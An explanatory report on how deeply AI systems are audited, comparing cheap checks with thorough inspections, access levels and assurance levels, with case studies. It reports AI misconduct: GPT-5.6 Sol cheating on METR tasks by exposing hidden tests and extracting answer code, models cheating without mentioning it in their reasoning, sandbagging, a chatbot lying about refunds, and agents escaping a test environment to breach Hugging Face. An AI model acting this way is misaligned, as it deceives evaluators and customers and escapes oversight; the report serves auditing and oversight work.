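# Low-cost audits and thorough inspection of deployed AI systems

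## What cheap checks and thorough inspections examine

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company behind it, to learn whether claims about the system are true or whether it meets a standard. Some audits are cheap checks, in which the examiner spends little on each system and sees little of it, as with a questionnaire, a document review, a standard benchmark or a short test through the public interface. Others are thorough inspections, in which the examiner has enough access, time and skill to test a claim against direct evidence instead of taking the company's word. Either kind can be reported as "the system passed an audit", so a reader who sees only that statement cannot tell how closely the examiner looked.

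### One assistant, five examinations

The example here is an invented online shop whose customer-service assistant can issue refunds, but the faults described below come from published tests and real incidents. The assistant consists of a language model rented from an outside developer, written instructions containing the refund policy, a filter that screens replies, a memory of earlier cases, and software tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and passing cases to a human. The shop claims that the assistant pays the refunds the policy allows, refuses the rest, and tells customers the truth about both.

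Deployed chatbots sometimes give customers false information. Fortune reported that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its assistant after it confirmed a false price to a customer. A typo in an email had seemed to more than double the price of the customer's subscription.

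The cheapest way to examine the shop's claim is to send a questionnaire. Someone at the shop ticks boxes to say that the assistant follows the refund policy and that staff review its decisions. The examiner learns only what the shop believes or is willing to write down. This is useful if the shop answers that nobody reviews refunds, but almost useless for finding a fault the shop doesn't know about.

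A document reviewer learns more, because she can read the rules. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test suite for service agents, includes a sample airline policy. After a cancelled flight, the agent may offer a certificate worth $100 per passenger, but only to certain classes of customer, and it must not bring up compensation unprompted. A careful reader can find gaps and contradictions in a policy like this without running the assistant. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the operator's instructions forbid the agent to tell a customer that a refund was denied and direct it to say that the request is with Finance, although nobody has sent it there. A reviewer who reads an instruction like that can find a serious fault in an afternoon, but she still does not know whether the assistant obeys its instructions or whether the file matches what is running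 today.

For a benchmark run, the examiner might use τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues published in 2024. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the agent being tested talks to simulated customers, follows policy rules and changes records in a database. The retail part has 115 tasks set in a fictitious shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which alter records, according to *CAST* (2026). The examiner can compare the resulting score with those of other assistants, but the test shop is not the one her assistant serves, and the choice of tasks limits which faults can show up. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) reports an error rate of 33.1% across nine models when a request involved several company policies at once. The models did much better on matching requests that involved one policy at a time. In most errors, the chatbot was right about what to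 provide but wrong about what to withhold, or the reverse. A benchmark made only of single-policy requests would therefore make a chatbot look more reliable than it is.

Over several weeks, outside testers pose as customers, combine requests, plead, lie, come back the next day with another story, and follow up whatever looks odd. They would probably catch the assistant promising money it cannot pay. They could easily miss the Finance fault, because "your request is with Finance" sounds plausible to anyone who cannot see Finance's queue. Memory faults are also hard to catch. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes an agent that remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to customers who signed for theirs. Testers who work on a clean copy of the assistant will not encounter the memories that cause this.

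Auditors who have months to spend and access to logs, internals and staff can compare every promise in the chat records with the payments and with Finance's queue. They can read the stored memories, switch off the reply filter to see what the model does without it, and ask who wrote the Finance instruction and why. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its scale of assurance levels for developers of the most capable models. It contrasts a few weeks of work, mostly through the model's programming interface, with months of work using internal documents, samples of logs and interviews across several departments. Even the longer audit would normally miss the model's internals in the shop's case, because the shop rents its model and has no internals to show. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of such a downstream company is fully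 credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system.

The five examinations do not rank neatly from weak to strong, because their value depends on whether the examiner can reach the evidence that bears on the claim. For the Finance fault, a reviewer with the right document does better than a team of testers without it.

### Access, depth and coverage

Auditors classify their access to a system by what they can reach. The usual terms come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets them out for AI and adds the last one below. The examples apply them to the refund assistant.

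- Black-box access: the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs, and nothing else. She types a refund demand into the chat window and reads the reply.
- Grey-box access: she also gets some internal information, such as the probabilities that the model gave to "approved" and "declined" before it wrote one of them.
- White-box access: she gets the full internals, including the weights (the numbers that the model learned in training), and can train the model further. She trains a copy on a few fraudulent refunds and sees whether its refusals survive.
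- Outside-the-box access: she gets documents, data, logs and staff that show how the company built the system and runs it. She compares the assistant's refund log with the shop's bank statements.

The other three kinds of access do not automatically include outside-the-box access. An auditor could have all of the model's weights and still not know that Finance never received a request. In practice, auditors rarely get the weights. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of leading models worked with the same public access as ordinary users.

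Depth is how much of one system an audit can see and test. Coverage is the share of relevant systems, versions, uses and moments in time that it reaches. Money spent on depth does not buy coverage. Suppose the auditors spend their months on the shop's English-language assistant as it stood in March. They have learned little about the German one, which has its own instructions, or about the April update. Brundage and colleagues call the error of judging a company by its most visible system "portfolio blindness". Their term for the other problem is configuration drift: someone changes a prompt, a filter or a tool, and the audit now describes a system that no longer exists. In the opposite direction, an online marketplace could send a questionnaire to a thousand shops and reach all of them at almost no depth. (Pipeline operators have in-line inspection, which measures the whole length of a pipe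 in service; software has no exact counterpart.)

Coverage is also inadequate when an auditor examines one part of a product and draws conclusions about the whole. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count by Rismani and colleagues in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. In the toilet-paper case, the mistake began in an email, which a test of the model alone would not have included.

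### What a pass is worth

Two probabilities describe how well a check detects a given fault. The detection rate, P(flag | fault), is the probability that the check flags a system with the fault. The false-alarm rate, P(flag | no fault), is the probability that it flags a system without the fault.

In an invented example, 200 shops run refund assistants, and 40 of the assistants have the Finance fault. A check flags 10 of the 40, a detection rate of 25%. It also flags 8 of the 160 sound assistants, a false-alarm rate of 5%. The other 182 assistants pass, and 30 of them have the fault. That is 16.5% of those that passed, compared with 20% of all the assistants before the check. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing about this fault from a pass, although the check did find ten real cases.

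A check has a separate detection rate for each kind of fault. The same benchmark may catch nearly every assistant that miscalculates a refund but hardly any that lie about Finance. A check can therefore be judged only against a specific fault, and measuring its detection rate requires a set of systems for which a better method has already established which ones have that fault.

### When a cheap check substitutes for a thorough inspection

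A cheap check substitutes for a thorough inspection when someone uses its result to make a decision that only a thorough inspection would support. Suppose the shop has a good τ-bench score. The score is reasonable evidence to help choose between two vendors. But the benchmark doesn't cover this shop's policy, tools or customers, so if the directors rely on the score to let the assistant pay refunds of any size without human approval, they have substituted a cheap check for a thorough inspection.

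Using a cheap check as a first filter is different from using it in place of a thorough inspection. The shop might score ten assistants, drop the worst six, and thoroughly inspect the remaining four before any of them handles money. It uses the scores only to choose which assistants to inspect, and it loses little if it wrongly drops a good one. But if the shop inspects only the assistants with bad scores and puts the others straight to work, the benchmark has replaced inspection for those others.

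Openly accepting less certainty is not substitution either, because the directors change the decision to fit the evidence they have. For example, the shop could cap automatic refunds at $30 and record that nobody has examined the logs. Weak evidence is then enough, because a wrong refund costs little.

People can mistake a check of procedures for evidence that safeguards work even when the auditor is honest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Anthropic, in the framework under assessment, committed to roughly annual outside reviews and limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer who works within that limit and states it has not misled anyone, but a customer who hears "externally reviewed" may still assume that the safeguards work.

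### Why people settle for less

Cost is the obvious reason to choose a cheap check over a thorough inspection, which takes up the time of the company's staff as well as the auditor's. *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of the AI accountability report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, lists the sources of cost that one commenter named: technical, legal and deployment expertise, test data creation, and computing power. Another commenter estimated audit costs at hundreds of thousands of dollars, a price that would rule out a thorough inspection for a small company.

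Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that access can also expose trade secrets and personal data, and that outsiders can extract training data or copy a model's abilities even through an ordinary programming interface. Casper and colleagues argue that on-site work, confidentiality contracts and restricted research interfaces could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level of existing business practices. The concern is also convenient for developers, who have strong incentives to limit access where no law requires it, as Casper and colleagues note.

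Even after a serious incident, an on-site investigation may be narrow. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

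Skilled auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues rank expanding the profession without losing quality among the most urgent problems, and they expect that auditing firms will often need subcontractors to cover evaluation, safety, security and governance. Deadlines make the shortage worse. Casper and colleagues observe that finding the right settings for further training a model can take weeks or months unless the developer shares its code with the auditor. A shop that wants to launch its assistant before Christmas will not wait that long, and if it changes the assistant every month, a finished audit may describe a version no longer in use.

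If a law or contract requires "an audit" without specifying what the auditor must see, the cheapest examination that can be called an audit will satisfy it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses the term for both internal audits by a company's own team and external audits by independent parties. Davis and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act calls for audits of quality management but offers little guidance on where in a system they should take place, who should take part or what they should evaluate. Casper and colleagues similarly complain that calls for audits often don't specify how much access auditors should have, and that companies have lobbied to keep that access narrow.

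### What cheap checks do well

Cheap checks are still useful. An examiner can repeat a benchmark next month, after the shop has changed its instructions, and see whether the score is different. Cheap checks also make it possible to compare companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded companies' commitments to external audit from their published frameworks, and gave the Emirati company G42 90%, OpenAI 50%, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 10% each. These grades measure promises rather than conduct, but they let a reader quickly compare what each company has promised. Confidential inspections tailored to each company would not have allowed that comparison. A small firm that can't afford months of auditors' work can also run a public benchmark itself.

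For some claims, more low-cost testing improves an audit more than deeper access does. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits of 1,650 small classifiers, in which an auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided that the auditor's own analysis model was reasonably large. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the classifier's outputs. The result depends on the company reporting those outputs honestly. When the simulated developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input, an auditor who saw only the final predictions could not tell true reports from false ones better than chance, however many queries she made. These were toy classifiers with five input features, so the numbers will not apply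 to a refund assistant, though the reasoning probably will.

A cheap check can also be enough to prove that a system has a fault. If a tester gets the assistant to promise a forbidden refund, no further access is needed. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), by Apollo Research, which audits AI systems for a living, argues that audits still reduce risk when they find some flaws and miss others. It also warns of false confidence. A questionnaire is better than no check if a shop still reads its refund logs every week, but worse than no check if a clean result leads the shop to stop reading them.

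## Choosing how deep an audit must go

An auditor can decide how deep to go by starting from the claim that someone wants to rely on. She writes the claim down, lists the ways it could be false, and works out what evidence would reveal each one. This evidence determines what access she needs, which largely determines the audit's time and price. A buyer who starts from a budget or a standard test finds out only afterwards which claims the result supports.

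The claim an audit tests can have more than one meaning. For example, "the hiring tool is fair" could mean that the tool selects men and women at similar rates, or that it gives similar scores to similar applicants. Cen and Alur (2024) give each meaning its own formula in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. A tool can satisfy one and violate the other, so an auditor can't tell what would count as a fault without choosing between them.

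### Similar selection rates

An audit might check the claim that a tool for screening job applicants has similar selection rates across groups. For two groups, the claim is true when |r₁ − r₂| ≤ η, where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of each group that the tool selects and η is the largest gap allowed.

The claim could be false in several ways. The rates may differ among actual applicants, though not in the sample the company tested. The company may have left out the months with the widest gap. Applicants who did not state their sex or race drop out of the comparison, and including them might change the result. The company may be running a different version from the one it tested. Recruiters may also favor one group when they choose the shortlist, even if the system scores the groups equally.

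To check all this, the auditor needs the tool's outputs for a realistic set of applicants, the applicant records with their dates and omissions, confirmation of the version in use, and the final shortlists. She does not need the model's weights. Cen and Alur reach a similar conclusion about New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools. Because the law concerns outcomes, they see no clear reason for more than black-box access once the auditor knows the makeup of the applicant pool.

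The auditor must also decide what to conclude when the evidence is thin. In a hypothetical case, a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, and the allowed gap is 5 percentage points. With so few applicants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points in the women's favour to 18 points in the men's. These data cannot rule out either compliance or a violation, so the tool passes if the auditor presumes that it complies and fails if she presumes that it does not.

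Cen and Alur point out that the choice of presumption also affects what the company hands over. If the auditor presumes compliance, the company has no reason to volunteer data. If she presumes noncompliance, the company has to supply enough data to show that it complies. For this claim, an auditor may gain more by changing the presumption than by asking for deeper access to the model.

### No help with a serious cyberattack

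Suppose a developer claims that one of its smaller models "cannot help with a serious cyberattack". This claim is about a maximum, the most dangerous help that any user could get with any request, whereas a selection rate is an average, which an auditor can estimate from a sample. One success would disprove the claim, and an auditor can't rule one out however many attempts fail.

| How the claim could be false | Evidence that would reveal it | Access needed |
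|---|---|---|
| The model helps when someone asks directly | Results on hacking tasks that the developer has not seen | Black-box |
| It refuses, but a cleverly worded request gets through | Weeks of attempts by skilled testers, and automated searches for such requests | Black-box for the testers, white-box for the most powerful searches |
| A filter hides help that the model itself would give | The same tests with the filter switched off | A version without safeguards |
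| The ability comes back after further training | Tests on a copy that the auditor has trained on a few harmful examples | Permission to train the model further |
| The model does badly on purpose when tested ("sandbagging") | Signs of concealed ability in the model's internals | Grey-box or white-box |
| The model helps when software links it to tools and lets it work through many steps | Tests in such a set-up | Black-box, plus the tools |

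Developers try to train harmful abilities out of their models, but Casper and colleagues note that these abilities can reappear when a user finds the right prompt or when someone trains the model further on a small number of examples. For a similar reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test versions without guardrails. The results show the worst case if the guardrails fail.

The auditor may not need every row. If the developer keeps the weights secure and sells no further training, she can narrow the claim to "the service as offered does not help with a serious cyberattack" and drop the row on further training. But she then relies on the weights staying secure, which someone has to check separately.

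A short audit supports only a modest conclusion. For a three-week examination through the programming interface, Brundage and colleagues give the example conclusion that the auditors "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Shortening this to "the model cannot help" makes a stronger claim, which the auditors avoided.

### Following the release rules

"The company follows its own release rules" is a claim about what people do. Suppose the rules require the safety team to run certain tests and a committee to approve the results before any release. The committee might sign off after the launch, a manager might grant exceptions, or staff might report only the favourable tests. The company might also apply the rules to public products while its engineers use a riskier model internally.

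None of this shows in the models' weights, so the auditor needs the release checklists, the decision records and the log of disputes that staff escalated to senior managers. She also needs to interview people in several departments, because usual practice may differ from the official procedure. Finally, she needs to rerun some of the company's tests, because well-kept records can describe poor tests.

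Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish three layers that an auditor can examine: the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and the governance that determines who may approve or stop a release. They rate governance audits as the cheapest and say the findings stay valid longest, because decision structures change slowly. But they warn that these audits can miss the actual technical state of a system. They cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 breach but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

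The auditor should also limit her conclusion to the releases she examined. To conclude that the company follows its rules in general, she needs a sample of releases that includes models the company never announced.

### How a true finding can mislead

An auditor can be right about the part she examined and still mislead people about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it. The examples below are invented, except for the thefts in the last one.

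- Portfolio blindness: the auditor confirms that the company's main chatbot went through every release step, while the engineers' internal assistant, which can change live code, went through none.
- Configuration drift: the hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates when the passing score is 70. A month later a recruiter raises it to 80, and the rates diverge. The same error occurs if the auditor tests a trial copy whose settings never matched the live tool.
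- Non-compositional safety: parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. The model refuses to write an attack program, but in six separate chats it answers six harmless-looking questions, and the user assembles the answers. The error can also run the other way, because strong controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe.
- Boundary mismatch: the company protects one boundary well and a more important one badly. It guards its public interface with passwords and abuse monitoring but keeps the weights on a poorly protected server, so a thief can run the model without any of the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

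An auditor can use these four as a checklist when listing the ways a claim could be false. Brundage and colleagues also conclude that the company as a whole is the best unit to audit. That makes sense for claims about a developer's overall risk, but less so for the selection-rate claim, because an employer who wants to know about one hiring tool does not need to inspect the vendor's data centre.

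### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that auditors can state how much confidence a conclusion deserves. They wrote the scale for companies that develop the most capable models and keep the weights private. It doesn't cover a shop or an employer that only uses such a model, though the questions about access and time still apply.

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Access | Main methods | What auditors can detect | What they cannot detect |
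|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; about $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning and output probabilities; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited adversarial testing; document review; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that only sophisticated methods bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
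| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; about $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Rerunning a sample of company tests; long adversarial testing; checks for sandbagging; confirming that the audited model is the deployed one | Negligence; departures from policy in the areas examined; cherry-picked results; basic security failures | Problems in unsampled areas; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
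| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed computing records; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion; hardware compromised before delivery |
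| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; sites and staff at short notice | Hardware verification; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the verification system itself | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

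The main difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is whether the conclusion rests on the company's word. At AAL-1, auditors take most company statements at face value, and Brundage and colleagues concede that such work would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields. An AAL-1 audit costs far more than a questionnaire but is not a fully thorough inspection. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but they still assume that the sampled areas are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. They stop assuming honesty only at AAL-3 and AAL-4. AAL-4 is for cases as demanding as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

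On this scale, the modest version of the cyberattack claim ("we found no evidence") belongs at AAL-1, and the release-rules claim needs at least AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier model developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The cost figures are estimates that Brundage and colleagues call very uncertain. They expect automation to reduce some costs, but auditors may need more computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving. A buyer can use the figures to judge whether a quote is the right order of magnitude, but not whether it is fair. The two columns on detection are also expert judgements, not measured rates.

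In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. One early example they cited came from METR, an organisation that evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, which reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

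The six-day outside investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach fell well short of the months of work and the system access that AAL-2 requires. A buyer offered an "AAL-2 audit" should check the offer against the duration, logs and interviews listed in the table before trusting the label.

Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. They know the work first-hand, but their employers would gain if more companies bought audits. Three work for METR, whose own review the paper counts as an early AAL-1 audit.

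### The dispute over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, while Cen and Alur argue that it is the minimum every auditor should have. These positions are compatible, because Cen and Alur accept that queries alone are sometimes not enough and that broader access allows a deeper audit.

Casper and colleagues begin with the limits of testing a model only through queries. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter. A tester with white-box access can calculate how small changes to an input would push the model towards a particular failure, and use this to guide her search. Some of the inputs found this way look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to type. A black-box tester also cannot examine the model separately from its filter, and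 learns little about why a failure happens.

Internal access can also provide better evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues consider a model that might adapt its answers to flatter a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which the model did not do so. An auditor with white-box access can test whether the model's internal state records that the user is conservative or liberal. If she finds no such record, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues admit that these methods are imperfect and still under development.

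Cen and Alur instead compare access to the finished model with access to its training data, its training procedure or its untrained design. The same data or procedure can produce many models that behave differently. An auditor therefore cannot learn how a system behaves just from knowing how developers built it, but she can find out by querying it.

Black-box access also has practical advantages, according to Cen and Alur. The auditor can reuse a test after the developer changes the model's design, apply it to many systems, and try situations that have not yet come up. The company does not have to reveal its code or data.

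Querying a system reveals nothing about its developer's intentions or practices. Around 2017, Facebook began giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when it ranked posts, which amplified emotional content. The company detected the problem only in 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the ranking formula might have questioned the weighting much earlier.

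The results of a black-box audit match how the system would behave in practice only if the company lets the auditor query the same system that it gives to customers. Cen and Alur overstate this advantage of black-box audits when they write that the match is guaranteed. They also list guaranteeing that the auditor and customers get the same system among the problems for future work.

The disagreement is about how much access an audit should start with and who must justify changing it. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes call for close scrutiny. They fear that regulators will adopt today's black-box practice as the norm, and that weak audits will create unearned trust in the systems. Cen and Alur would start with queries and add access when the auditor can show a need for it. They consider full access often unnecessary, because a method meant for many systems cannot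 depend on the details of each one. They also focus on a different kind of fault. Cen and Alur work through a law about selection rates, while Casper and colleagues are mostly concerned with rare and severe failures.

Cen and Alur propose deciding when an auditor needs more access by treating the audit as a statistical test. The auditor sets the highest false-alarm rate she will accept and works out the best detection rate she can reach with the evidence available. If that detection rate is too low, she has a specific reason to ask for more access. Suppose one request in 100,000 triggers a fault. An auditor who sends 3,000 random requests has about a 3% chance of seeing it. She would need about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance, or access to the system's internals that would let her target her search better.

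This calculation works well for selection rates, where the auditor can describe the applicants and estimate the error. It works badly for the cyberattack claim because nobody knows in advance how rare the dangerous request is, or whether it exists. For claims about averages, it is reasonable to start with black-box access if the auditor checks the data and the version. For a claim that something never happens, Casper and colleagues' position is safer.

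### Giving access without leaking secrets

Besides the auditor's fee, deeper access brings security risks and legal difficulties. If someone leaks a model's weights, competitors gain a valuable asset and criminals can run the model without safeguards. Privacy law may restrict who can see the training data, and export controls may keep some information from foreign auditors. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor who works for several developers could carry information from one to another.

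One technical remedy is what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. The auditor runs her analysis program on the full model, on the company's servers, but cannot copy the weights. In a related proposal, the company first gives her a mock model and mock data so she can develop her tests. Either arrangement could still leak the weights, because some intermediate results would let her reconstruct them. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which the company can object to a particular request and someone else decides whether to allow it.

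These tools are at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The trial used secure hardware and software from the non-profit OpenMined to protect both the model and the tests, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Auditors who work on site can use computers that the company controls. Casper and colleagues compare on-site audits with those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. They suggest that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them. Brundage and colleagues propose borrowing the practice of "clean teams" from company mergers. These teams see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create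 a conflict of interest.

A company can also split the work between internal and outside auditors. Gomez and colleagues describe audits in which only the company's internal auditors see the most sensitive material, and outside specialists work from the internal auditors' answers. They cite METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, which relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions, with little direct inspection of the underlying evidence. This protects secrets but makes the outside review less thorough, because the reviewer has to take the company's word about anything she cannot see.

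Auditors also have secrets to protect, because a company that sees the test questions can train its model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that hide the auditor's work from the company, and a commitment from companies not to keep the questions or train on them without the auditor's consent.

Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, and state in the report what she could not examine. She can also narrow the claim until her evidence supports it. The buyer then has to judge whether the narrower claim is enough for the decision at hand.

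## What deeper examination of AI systems has found

In several recent cases, the same AI model, test or result received both a quick check and a closer one. The closer check sometimes changed a figure by a large factor and sometimes added little.

### Three readings of one test

METR (2026) reported in June on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, there are over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

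GPT-5.6 Sol passed some tasks by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that exposed information about the hidden tests used for marking. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up.

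An evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether a model passed a task this way or honestly. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, passes four by cheating and fails three. Its success rate depends on how the evaluator counts the four cheated passes, as the second column shows.

| How the evaluator counts cheating | Success rate (invented example) | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
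|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 3 of 10, or 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all: the runs are discarded | 3 of 6, or 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of runs. METR considers none of them robust. A run in which the model cheated is weak evidence of whether it could have solved the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability and counting it as a success may overstate it. Discarding these runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. The lowest figure, with its wide interval, is the relevant one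 for a buyer who wants to know whether the model will do long jobs as instructed.

Even that figure depends on how much of the cheating METR caught. METR does not explain in its post how it searched the runs or say how many cases it might have missed. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

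*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for cheating. A language model reads the full record of another model's reasoning and actions and flags suspicious steps. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it misses by testing it on cases people had found by hand. Staff also read transcripts before AISI publishes a capability result.

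Every model in AISI's analysis sometimes tried to cheat. Cheaper detection methods did not work well. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

### Audits of the tests themselves

An evaluator can read every transcript and still reach a wrong result if the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model reads a bug description and writes a fix, which passes or fails based on hidden tests. OpenAI released it in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

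OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second, closer review. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The review found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", so a working repair that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features the description omitted.

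The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model often failed. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Some of the 362 problems outside the audit may have tests so lenient that wrong repairs pass.

Even 16.4% is enough to spoil comparisons between the best models, which scored about 81% by then. If all 82 problems were impossible to solve honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI suspected that models had seen some solutions in training, so it had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Flawed tests had therefore lowered the scores and memorised answers had raised them, but neither effect could be seen from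 the total scores.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but in July 2026 it audited that one too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

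This deeper review did not cover the 445 unflagged tasks, so the estimate leaves out any broken tasks that the filter missed. Some "broken" tasks can still be passed. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, but the limit would be at most about 73% if every broken task were impossible. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete repairs, which can make a model look better than it is.

OpenAI had an interest in these findings, because a flaw in the test can excuse a failure by its own models. But the research organisation Epoch AI did its own review and also marks the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

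### Larger budgets for the same test

Evaluators usually limit how much work a model may do on each task, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. For *More compute, more capability*, AISI gave the same models the same hacking tasks with small and large token budgets. For the most capable models, the length of task they could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

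Models completed about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly reported that the models could not carry out this attack. Evidence like this seriously undermines claims such as "the model cannot help with a serious cyberattack".

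Extra inference compute helps more on some tasks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares results across seven benchmarks. Giving models more compute than evaluators typically allow brought considerable gains in advanced mathematics and hacking, but much smaller ones on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, and on two software-engineering benchmarks. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own answers, for example by running code.

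A buyer can ask for the model's score at two budgets. If the score is still rising at the larger budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has levelled off, testing with an even larger budget will probably add little.

### Testing with the safeguards switched off

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in a simulation with its cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking activity, switched off.

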